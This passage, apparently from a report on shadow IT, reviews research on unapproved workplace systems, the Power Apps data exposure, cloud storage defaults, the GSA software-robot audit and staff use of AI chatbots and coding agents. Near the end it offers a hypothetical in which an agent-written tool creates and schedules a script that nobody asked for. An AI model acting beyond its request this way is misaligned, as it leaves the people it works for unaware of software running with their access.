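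The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. The experimenters compared people's opinions of one official system, but they didn't improve the system and measure whether fewer people left it. The better performance is also hard to interpret, because more motivated people may do better with any tool. Finally, participants in the laboratory didn't have to wait months for central IT to answer a request, as employees might.

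The interview studies on the other side also have a weakness, because employees who have to explain why they broke a rule will often blame the official software. The experiment suggests that people who use shadow IT accept excuses easily. Both accounts are probably partly true. A good file-sharing service will win over staff who had no way to send large files, but some keen employees will keep looking for something better. Approved alternatives are still worth offering, but a company will also need a way to find the unapproved services that employees still use.

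### Finding cloud services in traffic logs

Before AI agents, searching network traffic was one of the main technical ways to find unapproved cloud services. Many companies send staff web traffic through a firewall or a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the internet. The firewall or proxy logs each connection, typically with the time, user or device, site name and amount of data. Central IT compares the site names with a catalog of known cloud services and removes the approved ones. At the mail-order company, the remaining list might show that 14 people in marketing had sent three gigabytes in a month to an unfamiliar file-sharing site. Somebody could then ask them what they used it for.

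The volume is useful for deciding where to look first, because one visit to a site may mean only that someone read its home page. But encryption normally hides the content, so a customer list and holiday photographs can look the same in the log. An employee's private account with an approved service can also look like the company's own account. Traffic from phones on mobile networks and traffic between two outside services bypass the company's proxy. If the refund tracker's nightly job runs on the hosting company's server, the log won't include its calls to the language model.

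Klotz and colleagues note that employees may also bypass technical monitoring on purpose. They list several other ways to find shadow IT, including scans of the software on people's devices, staff surveys, reviews of the company's systems and help-desk requests. When somebody calls about a product the help desk has never heard of, central IT learns of a shadow system without searching for it. Offering to support such products may bring in more of these calls.

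### Ninety-nine shadow systems in three companies

In *Managing Shadow IT Instances* (2014), Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden examined one process or department at each of three companies between July 2012 and June 2013, spending three to four months on each. They relied mostly on documents and conversation.

| Company | Part examined | Shadow systems found |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss insurer, 1,300 employees | Benefits statements | 6 |
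| German engineering company, 47,500 employees | Order management in a manufacturing unit | 52 |
| German electronics manufacturer, 5,500 employees | Corporate marketing | 41 |

The researchers began with each company's existing records, such as process manuals, software inventories and help-desk reports, and asked IT staff which systems were official. They then interviewed people who knew the work well, for one to two hours each, and mapped every system that supported each step. They corrected the map after a second round of interviews. This method can find spreadsheets and self-built databases that would never appear in a traffic log, but it misses any system that everyone interviewed has forgotten or wants to keep quiet about, so the counts are minimums. They also cover only one part of each company, so scaling them up to the whole company would be guesswork.

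The researchers and the companies' staff then scored each system from 0 to 10 on a set of criteria and combined the results into two scores, one for importance and one for quality. Importance included the system's strategic value and its possible effects on security, legal compliance and official systems. Quality included how well the system was built and whether its information was reliable. Each company chose its own weights, which can change the scores considerably. For example, a system that scores 2 for strategic value and 9 for security averages 5.5 with equal weights, but 7.25 if security counts three times as much. Scores from different companies are therefore not comparable, though they can still help one company decide which systems to deal with first.

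Important systems of poor quality were the most urgent, and the companies tended to rebuild them, merge them with similar ones or move them into official systems. At the engineering company, for instance, a department had built an innovative product database and put it on its own web server, and the company decided to rebuild it as part of the official architecture. Where an important system was already fairly good, the companies divided the work. Central IT took over tasks that were routine for it, such as maintaining hardware, and the department kept the calculations that required knowledge of the business. The companies only needed to register and monitor small systems of reasonable quality.

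The companies found no system that they thought they should simply abandon. In a later paper on three companies, *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* (2017), Zimmermann and colleagues report that in 62% of cases the companies rebuilt the system or moved some of the work to central IT. Finding shadow IT created more work for central IT in most cases, and an organization that searches for it without setting aside staff for that work will end up with a long list of unresolved problems.

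People at the three companies thought the method reduced risks and made work more efficient. But Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure incidents before and after, and they took part in the discussions themselves, which they acknowledge as a possible bias.

### What became of 27 shadow systems after discovery

In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) studied what organizations do with a shadow system once they know about it. They conducted 35 interviews with 29 people, mostly in 2015 and 2016, and profiled 27 systems at 17 organizations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. Some interviewees had built or used the systems, and others had to control or replace them. Shadow systems often come to light through events such as a reorganization, a large IT project or a breakdown. One company discovered a set of administrators' tools while installing Windows 7.

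The appendix that Fürstenau and colleagues published lists the outcome for each system.

| Outcome | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phased out with no replacement | 4 | A route computer in a recycling company's trucks |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | A hospital's service for doctors to confer, based on Google Hangouts |
| Kept, with central IT in charge | 4 | A bank's system for delivering market data |
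| Kept, with the business unit in charge | 8 | A reinsurer's simulation of natural disasters |

Only four of the 27 systems disappeared without a successor. In the other 23 cases the organization still needed the work done, and 12 of those systems survived. Zimmermann and colleagues recorded no abandoned systems, but they counted it as renovation when the insurer replaced a self-built tool for customer issues with a new workflow system. Fürstenau and colleagues would have called that a replacement, so the two sets of results are closer than they first appear.

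They explain the outcomes mainly by technical and social weaknesses. A technical weakness lies in the system's foundations or its links to other systems, such as an outdated platform. A social weakness lies in the people, suppliers and tasks around the system. For example, the only person who understands it may be about to retire, or the supplier may go out of business. The route computer had both kinds of weakness. Its platform, Windows CE, soon became outdated, and the software company behind the route computer went bankrupt after a consultant had set the price too low. The recycling company did not think the task important enough to buy something new before a larger IT project was finished.

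Combining the article's descriptions with the totals in its appendix gives a strikingly clean split.

| Weaknesses | Systems discontinued | Systems kept |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and social | 14 | 0 |
| Technical only | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

No system with a social weakness survived, but two of the three with only a technical weakness did. A competent owner can sometimes keep an awkward system going, and perhaps nobody wants to take over one that only a departed colleague understood. The refund tracker would have a social weakness from the start, because its builder can't read its code and nobody else has seen it.

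The split is probably too clean, though. The people interviewed already knew what had happened to each system, and someone explaining why a system was shut down will naturally talk about its faults. Fürstenau and colleagues also define these weaknesses as forces that drive an organization to discontinue a system, which makes the explanation nearly circular. A better test would rate a system's weaknesses when it is discovered and check a few years later what happened to it.

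Weaknesses don't explain who ends up in charge or whether a discontinued system gets a successor. For that, the researchers looked for combinations of circumstances that at least two systems with the same outcome shared. They found six combinations, which cover 22 of the 27 systems:

- **Phased out (3 systems).** The system was small and had both kinds of weakness, its task mattered little, IT policies were relaxed, and the business unit and central IT distrusted each other.
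- **Replaced despite distrust (5 systems).** The system was small and weak in both ways, but its task mattered. At a reinsurer, outside consultants maintained an Excel tool for calculating damage ratios, and the company replaced it when it moved to another version of Excel.
- **Replaced with trust (4 systems).** An IT services company had a planning database with a chaotic structure that depended on one person. Managers involved him in creating its replacement instead of treating him as a culprit, so he was willing to contribute what he knew.
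- **Taken over by central IT (3 systems).** These were widely used, important and sound, and the organizations had strict IT policies.
- **Kept by the business unit, large (2 systems).** At one bank, the marketing unit blocked central IT's attempt to gain more control over its customer system, although the bank did add the system to its official list.
- **Kept by the business unit, small (5 systems).** Central IT at the reinsurer with the disaster simulation lacked the staff and knowledge to run it.

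Wide use gave systems some protection, as organizations discontinued only two of the eight widely used ones. One of the two was a file service that enthusiasts had secretly hosted in the company's own data center, and it was technically simple enough to switch from. Policy also seems to have mattered, but mostly in determining who took control of good systems. An organization that relies on strict rules should expect central IT to take over the best systems that staff build.

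Each combination is based on only two to five systems, so these are hypotheses, as Fürstenau and colleagues acknowledge. They spoke to only one person about most systems, and they asked for cases that people considered critical or revealing. Unremarkable, forgotten systems are therefore likely to be missing, and a full count could show that organizations phased out a quite different share. The four outcomes also don't show whether anyone deleted the old data and closed the old accounts.

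### The US directive on finding devices automatically

Interviews are too slow for an organization that needs an up-to-date picture every week. On October 3, 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to search their networks automatically. A hacking campaign that targeted products from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, had made clear how little CISA could see of those networks. The order, Binding Operational Directive 23-01, gave agencies until April 3, 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Industrial Cyber's *CISA BOD 23-01 transforms FCEB agencies, with progress led by asset detection* sets out the intervals:

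- **Every 7 days**, agencies must run an automated search for devices on their networks.
- **Every 14 days**, they must check the devices they have found for known vulnerabilities.
- **Within 72 hours**, the results must go to a federal dashboard.
- **Within 72 hours of a request from CISA**, an agency must be able to carry out an extra search.

CISA's implementation guidance (2022) describes two ways to find devices on an agency's network. The agency can try to contact every possible address, or it can watch traffic and note any device it hasn't seen before. Contacting every address is practical only on smaller IPv4 networks. A standard IPv6 subnet has 2^64 addresses, which would take more than 580,000 years to scan at a million addresses a second.

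The 14-day rule requires agencies to start a new vulnerability scan every 14 days, even if the last one has not finished, because scans of large networks can take longer than that. An agency can therefore follow the rule without ever having complete scan results.

The directive would also miss most of the software staff had been buying. It covers long-lived assets with a network address, such as laptops, printers and rented servers that an agency controls. It excludes online software that an outside company manages, as well as containers, which are short-lived packages for running programs. CISA states that the directive does not cover software management. A scan might find an employee's laptop but miss the online software account the employee opened on it.

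Public results are hard to find. According to Industrial Cyber's *New OMB guidance focuses on federal data collection, privacy management requirements*, a memorandum from the White House budget office said that in the third quarter of the 2023 fiscal year CISA would start supplying data on how often and how completely agencies scanned. That data would make it possible to track compliance, but complying with a scanning schedule does not necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

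The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the monitoring program behind the dashboard using survey results from 23 agencies. It recommended that the government address problems with the quality of the data and issue updated guidance on managing cloud assets.

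## Low-code apps and software robots, 2016 to 2023

Central IT could also give staff an approved place to build their own software, besides searching for software they had bought. A low-code platform lets people assemble applications from ready-made parts, such as forms, tables and links to other systems, with little or no programming. Microsoft released its version, Power Apps, in late 2016. Software robots, which copy a person's clicks and typing, spread through offices in the same years. They let employees automate tasks in an old system without changing the system itself.

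With both products, central IT chose the platform and decided which data staff could connect to it. Staff could then build without waiting for approval of each app, and the platform enforced central IT's rules. *The Impacts of Low/No-Code Development on Digital Transformation and Software Development* (2021) argues optimistically that security and privacy are "guaranteed" because central IT controls the data and applications, and that apps made from secure parts should automatically be secure. Much of the support for these claims comes from OutSystems, which sells such a platform.

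An app built from secure parts isn't necessarily secure. A builder can connect a secure database to a secure web page and still publish records that should be private. A platform can also enforce only the rules that someone has set up in it, so its default settings matter a lot.

### How Microsoft's platform enforces rules

Power Apps is part of the Power Platform, which also includes a tool for automated workflows. Central IT can divide the platform into environments, each with its own apps, workflows, data and list of people who may build there. A company might keep experiments in one environment and finance apps in another, so that a mistake in an experiment can't change the accounts. But the platform comes with a default environment where every licensed employee can build. Unless central IT steers people elsewhere, apps that whole departments rely on can end up there alongside abandoned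 experiments.

Data policies limit which sources an app may combine. The platform reaches other systems through ready-made links called connectors, which central IT sorts into business, non-business and blocked groups. An app can use business connectors or non-business connectors, but not both. If the analyst had built her refund tracker on this platform, with the payments system in the business group and the outside language model in the non-business group, the platform would have stopped the nightly job that sends customers' complaints to the model, without anyone inspecting the job.

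However, no such policy applies until an administrator creates one. The grouping is also coarse. If central IT moved the language model into the business group for one team, every other builder under the same policy could also send it customer data.

Because the apps run on the platform, central IT automatically gets a list of them. Administrators can see each app's name, owner and environment. A free kit from Microsoft combines the lists from all environments into one database. The list covers only what staff build on the platform, though, and central IT would still have to ask what each app is for.

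When an app's owner leaves the company, an administrator can assign the app to someone else. That would be much harder with the analyst's actual tracker, which is spread across her own laptop and accounts. Even after an app is reassigned, a workflow that signs in to other systems through the former owner's account may stop until the new owner connects her own, and she still has to learn what the workflow does.

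### The Power Apps exposure of 2021

Customers also used Power Apps to build portals, which are websites for people such as job applicants, suppliers or patients. On May 24, 2021, an analyst at UpGuard, a company that sells security monitoring, found a portal where anyone could read a list of personal information without signing in.

UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) explains the cause. Portals displayed data from database tables through lists, and a builder could switch on a feed that let other programs fetch a list from a web address. The tables had permissions that would have kept strangers out, but those permissions did not apply to a list unless the builder also turned on a separate setting for it. That setting was off by default, so a builder could write careful permissions that had no effect.

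Adding a standard ending to a portal's address brought up the names of its lists, so open lists were easy to find. UpGuard found more than a thousand across a few hundred portals. It notified 47 organizations of exposed personal information and counted 38 million records in total.

| Organization | Some of what anyone could read |
|---|---|
| J.B. Hunt, a trucking company | 905,228 contact records, 253,288 of them with what looked like a US Social Security number |
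| State of Indiana | COVID-19 case and contact records of 749,618 people |
| Denton County, Texas | 632,171 records of vaccination appointments |
| American Airlines | 398,890 contact records, and 470,400 more in a list called "test" |
| Microsoft | 332,000 records of people on its global payroll |

The total is the number of records, not people. Indiana's two main lists contained 1,087,240 records, about 1.4 for each person affected. Exposed data was not necessarily stolen. Indiana confirmed from Microsoft's access logs that only UpGuard had downloaded its data. The state had to ask Microsoft for the logs because Power Apps customers could not see them directly.

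UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on June 24. Microsoft closed the case five days later, saying it had "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design". The documentation warned builders that the feed would be public if they left the permissions setting off, and UpGuard accepted that this was not strictly a software vulnerability. But several government bodies had missed the problem in security reviews of their portals. Microsoft's own teams had also made the mistake despite the warning, so a county health department could hardly be expected to avoid it.

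UpGuard then contacted the affected organizations itself. Most closed the exposure within days. New York's transit authority took two weeks because UpGuard's messages did not reach anyone who could fix the problem until an acquaintance supplied a contact.

Microsoft later alerted government customers, released a tool for checking portals and turned the permissions setting on by default for new portals. A Microsoft representative told Jercich, in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*, that only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way. The representative also said that the company's main design tool already had strong privacy settings by default, and that Microsoft was working on the alternative tools. Two builders who made the same portal could therefore have got different default protection, depending on which tool they used.

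The new default did not end data exposures on the product, which Microsoft has since renamed Power Pages. *Microsoft Power Pages* (Costello, 2024) describes organizations that exposed sensitive personal data by giving anonymous visitors excessive permissions. Costello works for a company that sells protection against such mistakes, but the cases still illustrate a limit of safe defaults. A safe default protects a builder who forgets a setting, but not one who grants access without understanding who will get it.

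### Amazon blocks public access to new storage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stores customers' files in containers called buckets. Buckets had always been private by default, as AWS's *Heads-Up* points out, and became public when a customer changed the permissions. In 2018 AWS added a block that rejects any attempt to make a bucket public. The block was on by default for buckets that people created on the AWS website, but not for those that their programs created.

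In April 2023 AWS extended the block to all new buckets, however customers create them. The rollout began on April 5, and AWS (2023) confirmed on April 28 that it had reached every region. Customers can still make a bucket public, but they must first remove the block, which requires a separate permission. The extension matters for agent-built software because an agent usually creates storage by running code, so a default that worked only on the website would have missed most of that storage.

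AWS also switched off access control lists, an older way of granting access, for new buckets. *Stratosphere* (2023), an academic search for vulnerable storage, found 636 supposedly private AWS buckets whose lists let anyone change the permissions, even though the buckets had started out private. They made up 5% of the private buckets whose permissions the researchers could read.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has measured how many of its customers' storage buckets are public. Its figures also cover Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where new storage accounts have blocked public access by default since November 2023.

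| Year | AWS buckets that were public | AWS buckets with the block | Azure containers that were public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2% | not reported | not reported |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 73% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1.48% | 79% | 2.6% |

Only the 2022 figure predates AWS's change, and it is a poor baseline. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) sampled just over 600 organizations and counted a bucket as public if its permissions met certain criteria. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) sampled thousands of organizations and counted buckets that were "effectively public". The drop from 2% to 1.5% could come from the change in sample or definition.

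The next year's figures are easier to compare and show almost no change in exposure on AWS. Even a default that applies only to new buckets should gradually lower the public share as customers add blocked buckets. If they had added enough to raise the blocked share from 73% to 79%, and nothing else had changed, the public share would have fallen to about 1.2%. Perhaps it barely changed because customers deliberately made some new buckets public, for instance to hold website images, or because organizations new to the sample brought old public buckets with them.

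Azure's public share fell by almost half, which looks more like an effect of the new default. But Datadog did not separate new storage from old, so part of the drop may come from customers who closed old containers. Datadog concluded that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", a claim that gets some support from the Azure figures and very little from the AWS figures.

AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) told customers that existing buckets would not change, so someone still has to check them. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, also says that existing buckets were not changed and reports that adoption of public-access blocks was leveling off.

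### Why defaults matter

Secure defaults matter because builders may not know which settings to check. An operations analyst who has never heard of table permissions will not look for the setting, and a written warning helps only if she reads it and recognizes that it applies to her. The Power Apps case suggests that reviewers can miss the problem too. The supplier can change the default once and protect every new app, including those that central IT will never find. Some AI app-building tools later repeated the mistake by making new apps public by default.

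Datadog's figures on a setting for servers rented from AWS are better evidence than the bucket figures, because they compare new servers with old ones. The setting makes it harder for an attacker to steal a server's credentials. In 2022, when customers had to turn it on themselves, only 7% of servers enforced it. AWS then made it the default in a popular server template and let customers make it the default for a whole region. By 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. More people also knew about the danger by then, so the change in defaults may not be the only cause.

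People also keep unsafe defaults. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined the keys that let programs use AI models on the large cloud services. Azure automatically creates long-lived keys with each AI resource, and 97% of Azure organizations leave that setting in place. Among organizations that use Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, only 17% use its long-lived keys. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since an Azure key may exist without anyone using it, but a thief could still use that key.

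Secure defaults can require changes to existing programs, as AWS warned customers whose programs relied on public buckets. More importantly, a supplier can't know who inside a company should see what, so somebody who knows the work has to narrow access further. If the mail-order company's platform let only signed-in colleagues open the refund tracker, strangers could not read it, but the warehouse staff could still look up every customer's refunds.

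### Software robots at the General Services Administration

In 2018 the White House budget office recommended that federal agencies use software robots for repetitive administrative work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government buildings and purchasing, started its program that year. By December 2022 the agency had 119 active robots and had retired 24 others. The robots were not shadow IT, because two offices built and deployed them, one of them part of central IT, and the agency had written security rules for them.

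The agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined the program between October 2022 and March 2024. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) describes three required checks that the program had not carried out. The program never developed automatic monitoring to alert managers if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it was allowed to. Custodians, the employees who ran the robots, were supposed to review the activity logs every week, but nobody had given them access. The program also did not complete the full annual review that each robot was supposed to have before it could continue.

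Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. This was a fair objection to the weekly reviews, which would have come to more than 6,000 a year for 119 robots. But in February 2023, the agency published a policy that dropped all three checks instead of replacing them with lighter ones. According to the revision history in GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), the agency had adjusted its documentation requirements to match "current practices".

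The auditors also read the security plans of 16 systems that robots used. These plans should describe everything that connects to a system, so that its managers can decide what protection it needs. None of the 16 plans met the robot policy's requirements, and seven did not mention robots. After the auditors told the agency, it changed these requirements to "suggested actions".

The agency did worst at retiring robots. Once a robot was out of use, its custodians and developers no longer needed access to it or to the systems and data behind it. The agency failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of the 56 custodians assigned to its 24 retired robots. Seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a robot that had handled Social Security numbers. The agency had not removed access for any of the 13 developers. The program's director explained that when the program began, nobody had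 considered how to retire robots.

GSA accepted all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It argued that its policy required staff only to notify account managers within 14 days, and that it promptly disabled robots that were no longer needed. The 14-day deadline does refer to notification, and disabling a robot does reduce the danger, but neither point excuses a ten-month delay, because the custodians could still have reached the systems the robot had used. GSA also agreed to make the security-plan requirement compulsory again.

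Progress has been slow. During the audit, the agency introduced a 30-day process for removing custodians' access, but not developers'. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists four of the seven recommendations as open on March 31, 2026. The recommendation on removing access was no longer open, but those on assessing the robot policy as a whole and enforcing it were. GSA's *Semiannual Management Report to Congress* shows that the agency had moved their due date from July 2025 to August 2026.

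The program had a list of its robots, named custodians and a written policy, which companies looking for shadow IT usually lack. But it had no automatic control for when people failed to act. If custodians' access had expired on the day a robot went out of use, nobody would have had to remember to revoke it.

### Unused apps and leftover access

Central platforms make software easy to build, so software that nobody needs can easily accumulate. Independent counts of unused low-code apps are hard to find, but audits of software robots give some idea of the problem. The US housing department reported that 14 robots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year. According to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023), the department's inspector general found only seven distinct robots in use, saving 1,015 hours.

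GSA had claimed a much larger saving, more than 240,000 hours a year. Auditors reported in November 2023 that GSA had not checked the hours with the people who used the robots or tracked what the robots cost. Without verified hours and costs, an agency can't tell which robots to retire. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) found that GSA had taken appropriate action on both of the audit's recommendations.

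Excess access builds up in a similar way. Datadog found that 20% of AWS user accounts with an active key had one more than three years old in 2023, rising to 30% in 2026. Default settings can add to the excess. In 2024, a third of virtual machines on Google's cloud got sensitive permissions from a default account. These figures show that access accumulates even on platforms with good tools for limiting it. They cover professional developers as well as office staff, so they can't show whether staff-built apps are worse.

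Running a platform also takes more work than the original bargain implied. *Low-Code Paradox in DevOps* (2026) warns that governance takes a lot of effort, especially to set up tracking, alerts and compliance measures, and that some low-code platforms lack features for dealing with shadow IT. A company that buys a platform but assigns nobody to administer it may get new apps without the controls.

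Even so, a central platform seems clearly better than scattered tools. GSA's auditors could count the leftover accounts because the program had records of its robots and custodians, though some were incomplete, and managers promptly removed the last eight custodians' access once they knew about it. Nobody could do that for an app in a private account. Microsoft could also protect every new portal by changing one default, but the same centralization had let one bad default expose hundreds of portals. A company should therefore check a platform's defaults before inviting its staff to build there. It will also need a way to retire what staff stop using, such as a rule that switches off inactive apps.

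None of this requires a low-code product. *Civil Servants as Builders* (2025) proposes a central platform for government staff who write their own tools in Python and R. The tools would run inside the government's network, where only signed-in users could open them, and approval would be lighter than for a traditional IT project. The paper does not show that such a platform would have fewer incidents, but its proposal suits agent-built software better than Power Apps does, because an agent can write ordinary code and doesn't need ready-made parts.

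## From chatbot bans to agents that build software, 2023 to 2026

Staff could open a chatbot in a browser before central IT had chosen one for them. In 2023, three Samsung semiconductor engineers pasted confidential material into ChatGPT within a single month, including source code and meeting transcripts. Samsung then banned generative AI tools for its staff, but later reversed the ban and decided to develop its own AI tool, according to Vectra AI's *Shadow AI explained*.

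Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting threats on company networks, takes Samsung's chatbot ban as evidence that reactive bans fail. But it gives no figures on how many Samsung employees used chatbots during the ban. A company might also sensibly ban public chatbots until it has a private one, and lifting the ban then wouldn't mean the ban had failed.

Many employees elsewhere used AI against the rules or kept quiet about it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work, and used free public tools more often than ones their employer provided. In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

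Neither percentage measures shadow IT. An employee can break a policy with an approved chatbot by giving it a customer's medical details. She can also hide her use of a tool that central IT supplied by letting her manager believe she wrote a report unaided. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Some of the secrecy probably has more to do with getting credit for the work than with central IT.

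Workers asked directly about unapproved tools report very different rates of use. TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* reports that 53% of corporate knowledge workers admit using them. A Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, put the figure at 59% overall and 93% among executives and senior managers. But only 17% of 518 healthcare professionals said they had used an unauthorized tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. Most of the 57% in that headline had encountered such a tool without using it. Healthcare staff may be more careful because they handle patients' records, or they may be less willing to admit using these tools.

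### Do bans push AI use out of sight?

The usual evidence that bans backfire is a Software AG survey in which 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an opinion piece from April 2026, cites the survey to argue that prohibition drives the behavior underground. But the employees were predicting their own behavior, and they may comply once their access stops working. Vectra AI's list of key insights presents the prediction as actual behavior, with nearly half of employees who "continue" using personal accounts after a ban. Even if the prediction is accurate, a ban could stop many of the other 54%.

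*From Frontier to Shadow AI* provides some evidence on each side. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 energy, water and communications organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organization reported no shadow AI, which it credited to early, comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. People at the others said shadow AI was common, and some estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used it.

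The one success is hard to interpret, because an organization that blocks chatbots on its own network would also see no use there if everyone had switched to their phones. Several interviewees feared this. One said that on personal devices "we can't see it at all", and another pointed out that staff can photograph their screens. None of them had counted how many people had switched.

Most of these organizations preferred to watch what staff did and talk to them about it, but all of them blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, on government advice. Monitoring also takes work. At one organization, software that looks for sensitive data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, or about 60 every working day.

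Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline approach. Such a result depends on how many people the modelers assume will obey. People did disobey at the hospital group AdventHealth, where staff experimented with chatbots while formal policies restricted them, according to a customer story published by OpenAI.

Blocking AI tools very likely reduces their use on company machines. An unenforced written rule probably does much less, which would fit the mixed results of earlier research on deterring shadow IT. How much use moves to personal phones is still unknown. An employer could find out by anonymously surveying staff before and after a ban about AI use on both their phones and their work computers.

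### Where the 89% figure comes from

The alternative to a ban is to give staff an approved tool. Vectra AI states as a general rule that unauthorized use drops 89% when organizations do this, citing "Healthcare Brew, 2026". Elsewhere on the same page, it reports the 89% drop as the result at a single unnamed healthcare system, where clinicians also saved 32 minutes a day, and further down as the result at multiple "healthcare organizations".

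TechRadar also says the drop occurred at one healthcare system, and adds that the approved tools replaced a ban. Neither account names the system or cites a named study, and neither says what the system counted, over what period or among how many people. *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026), from Healthcare Brew's sister publication IT Brew, covers the survey of 518 healthcare professionals but doesn't include the 89% figure.

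The figure could mislead even if it is accurate. Suppose 100 clinicians secretly use ChatGPT and the hospital then buys a company version. If 89 of them switch to the new accounts, unauthorized use falls by 89% although nobody has changed how they work. The hospital would still gain, because its contract can restrict what the supplier does with patients' data. But the figure would be little help in predicting what would happen at a hospital that offered a tool its staff liked less than the one they were already using.

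A better-documented case shows how easily the effects of several controls get mixed up. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* reports that prompts to unapproved tools fell from 446 to 32 in 30 days. Aona sells the browser extension that the organization installed, which blocked unapproved tools and directed staff to Microsoft Copilot. Copilot was already the approved tool before the 30 days, so having an alternative had not been enough by itself. The count excluded anything staff typed into their phones.

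Across healthcare, the decline looks slower. Netskope, which sells web-security software, tracks the use of personal AI accounts at work. Its figure for healthcare fell from 87% to 71% in a year, according to TechRadar's *Healthcare workers are making a worrying amount of security mistakes at work*, and later reached 43%, according to Healthcare Digital's *Netskope Threat Labs*. If both reports measure the same thing, use of personal accounts has halved. The spread of approved tools over this period could have caused part of the drop, and so could software that stops sensitive data from leaving an organization. The share of organizations with such software rose from 31% to 54% in the first year.

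Approved and unapproved tools often exist side by side. TechTarget found that 79% of organizations officially offer AI services, yet more than half of knowledge workers admit using others. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* describes an IBM-sponsored study in which 80% of American office workers used AI but only 22% relied entirely on employer-provided tools. Quality may be part of the reason. In the Cybernews survey, 52% had approved tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. Timing also matters, because several of the Australian organizations introduced an approved tool after staff had got used to ChatGPT.

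Jessica Lamb, a McKinsey partner who advises healthcare companies, told IT Brew that shadow AI is "much less of a problem now" because most organizations have an approved model and clearer rules. This is one consultant's impression, but Netskope's figures show the same trend. A good approved chatbot probably reduces unapproved use substantially, but an organization should measure its own result rather than put 89% in its business case.

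### What changed when agents could build software

A chatbot conversation can leak data, but it leaves no program running afterwards. In 2023, the best model working without help solved only 1.96% of the 2,294 problems in SWE-bench, a test drawn from real software projects on GitHub. Agents have since become ordinary tools for programmers. GitHub's own coding agent created more than a million pull requests (proposed code changes) in its first five months. In another study that Canale and Soulis cite, programmers eventually accepted 83.8% of the pull requests generated with Anthropic's Claude Code.

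Building a small internal tool with an agent now takes very little time or money. Experiments on whether AI speeds up professionals have had conflicting results. In one, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well. In an earlier one, programmers using AI finished a well-defined task 55.8% faster. These trials used older tools and are limited evidence about the analyst who built the refund tracker. She could not have written it without an agent, so her alternatives were the Monday spreadsheet and a request to central IT.

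Agents also work with the employee's own permissions, whereas an unapproved file-sharing service in 2015 received only the files that people uploaded. People increasingly use agents to make changes as well as to look things up. In an analysis of 177,436 tools published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than only read or calculate, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

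An agent may write a program that is also an agent. Suppose the analyst asks her coding agent for a tool to chase overdue refunds, and it writes a small agent with access to the company's email. When a supplier later changes its data format, the small agent writes a conversion script and schedules it to run every night. The analyst didn't ask for the script and may not know it exists.

All this weakens the controls that employers used on chatbots. If the mail-order company banned its coding agent, the refund tracker would keep running, because it doesn't need the agent that wrote it. Replacing an unapproved chatbot with an approved one reduces shadow AI, but giving an employee an approved coding agent, like the analyst's, may only help her build more software that central IT doesn't know about.

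Blocking may work somewhat better on agents than on chatbots, because an agent on a personal phone can't open files on the company's network. But blocking would not stop someone who gave a home computer an access key to the payments system. China has already barred OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read email and run code, from government systems, according to TechRadar.

### Who is building with agents

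Professional developers have adopted agents quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, described agents as "not yet mainstream" in its 2025 developer survey. A year later, Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) were the clear leaders among coding agents in its survey of more than 30,000 people. Researchers who examined 128,018 GitHub projects estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of them already used coding agents.

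Even this use is partly hidden from the developers' employers. One security vendor examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, and that some servers were missing from the central inventory. Another vendor, Cycode, surveyed more than 400 security staff. According to Digital IT News' *AI-Generated Code*, 97% of their organizations used or were testing AI coding assistants, and 81% lacked visibility into how people used AI. Security vendors benefit from alarming figures, and "lacking visibility" can mean anything from incomplete records to no knowledge at all.

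The evidence on other staff is much thinner. The Australian interviewees reported no unapproved agents, but they were mostly senior people and could only report what they had noticed. One said managers learned of home-made systems for searching internal documents only when the builders wanted to share them. The interviews also don't cover anything after April 2026.

Several other figures suggest that more building could be under way, without showing who does it:

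- In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with coding agents. The builders could have been in marketing or in central IT.
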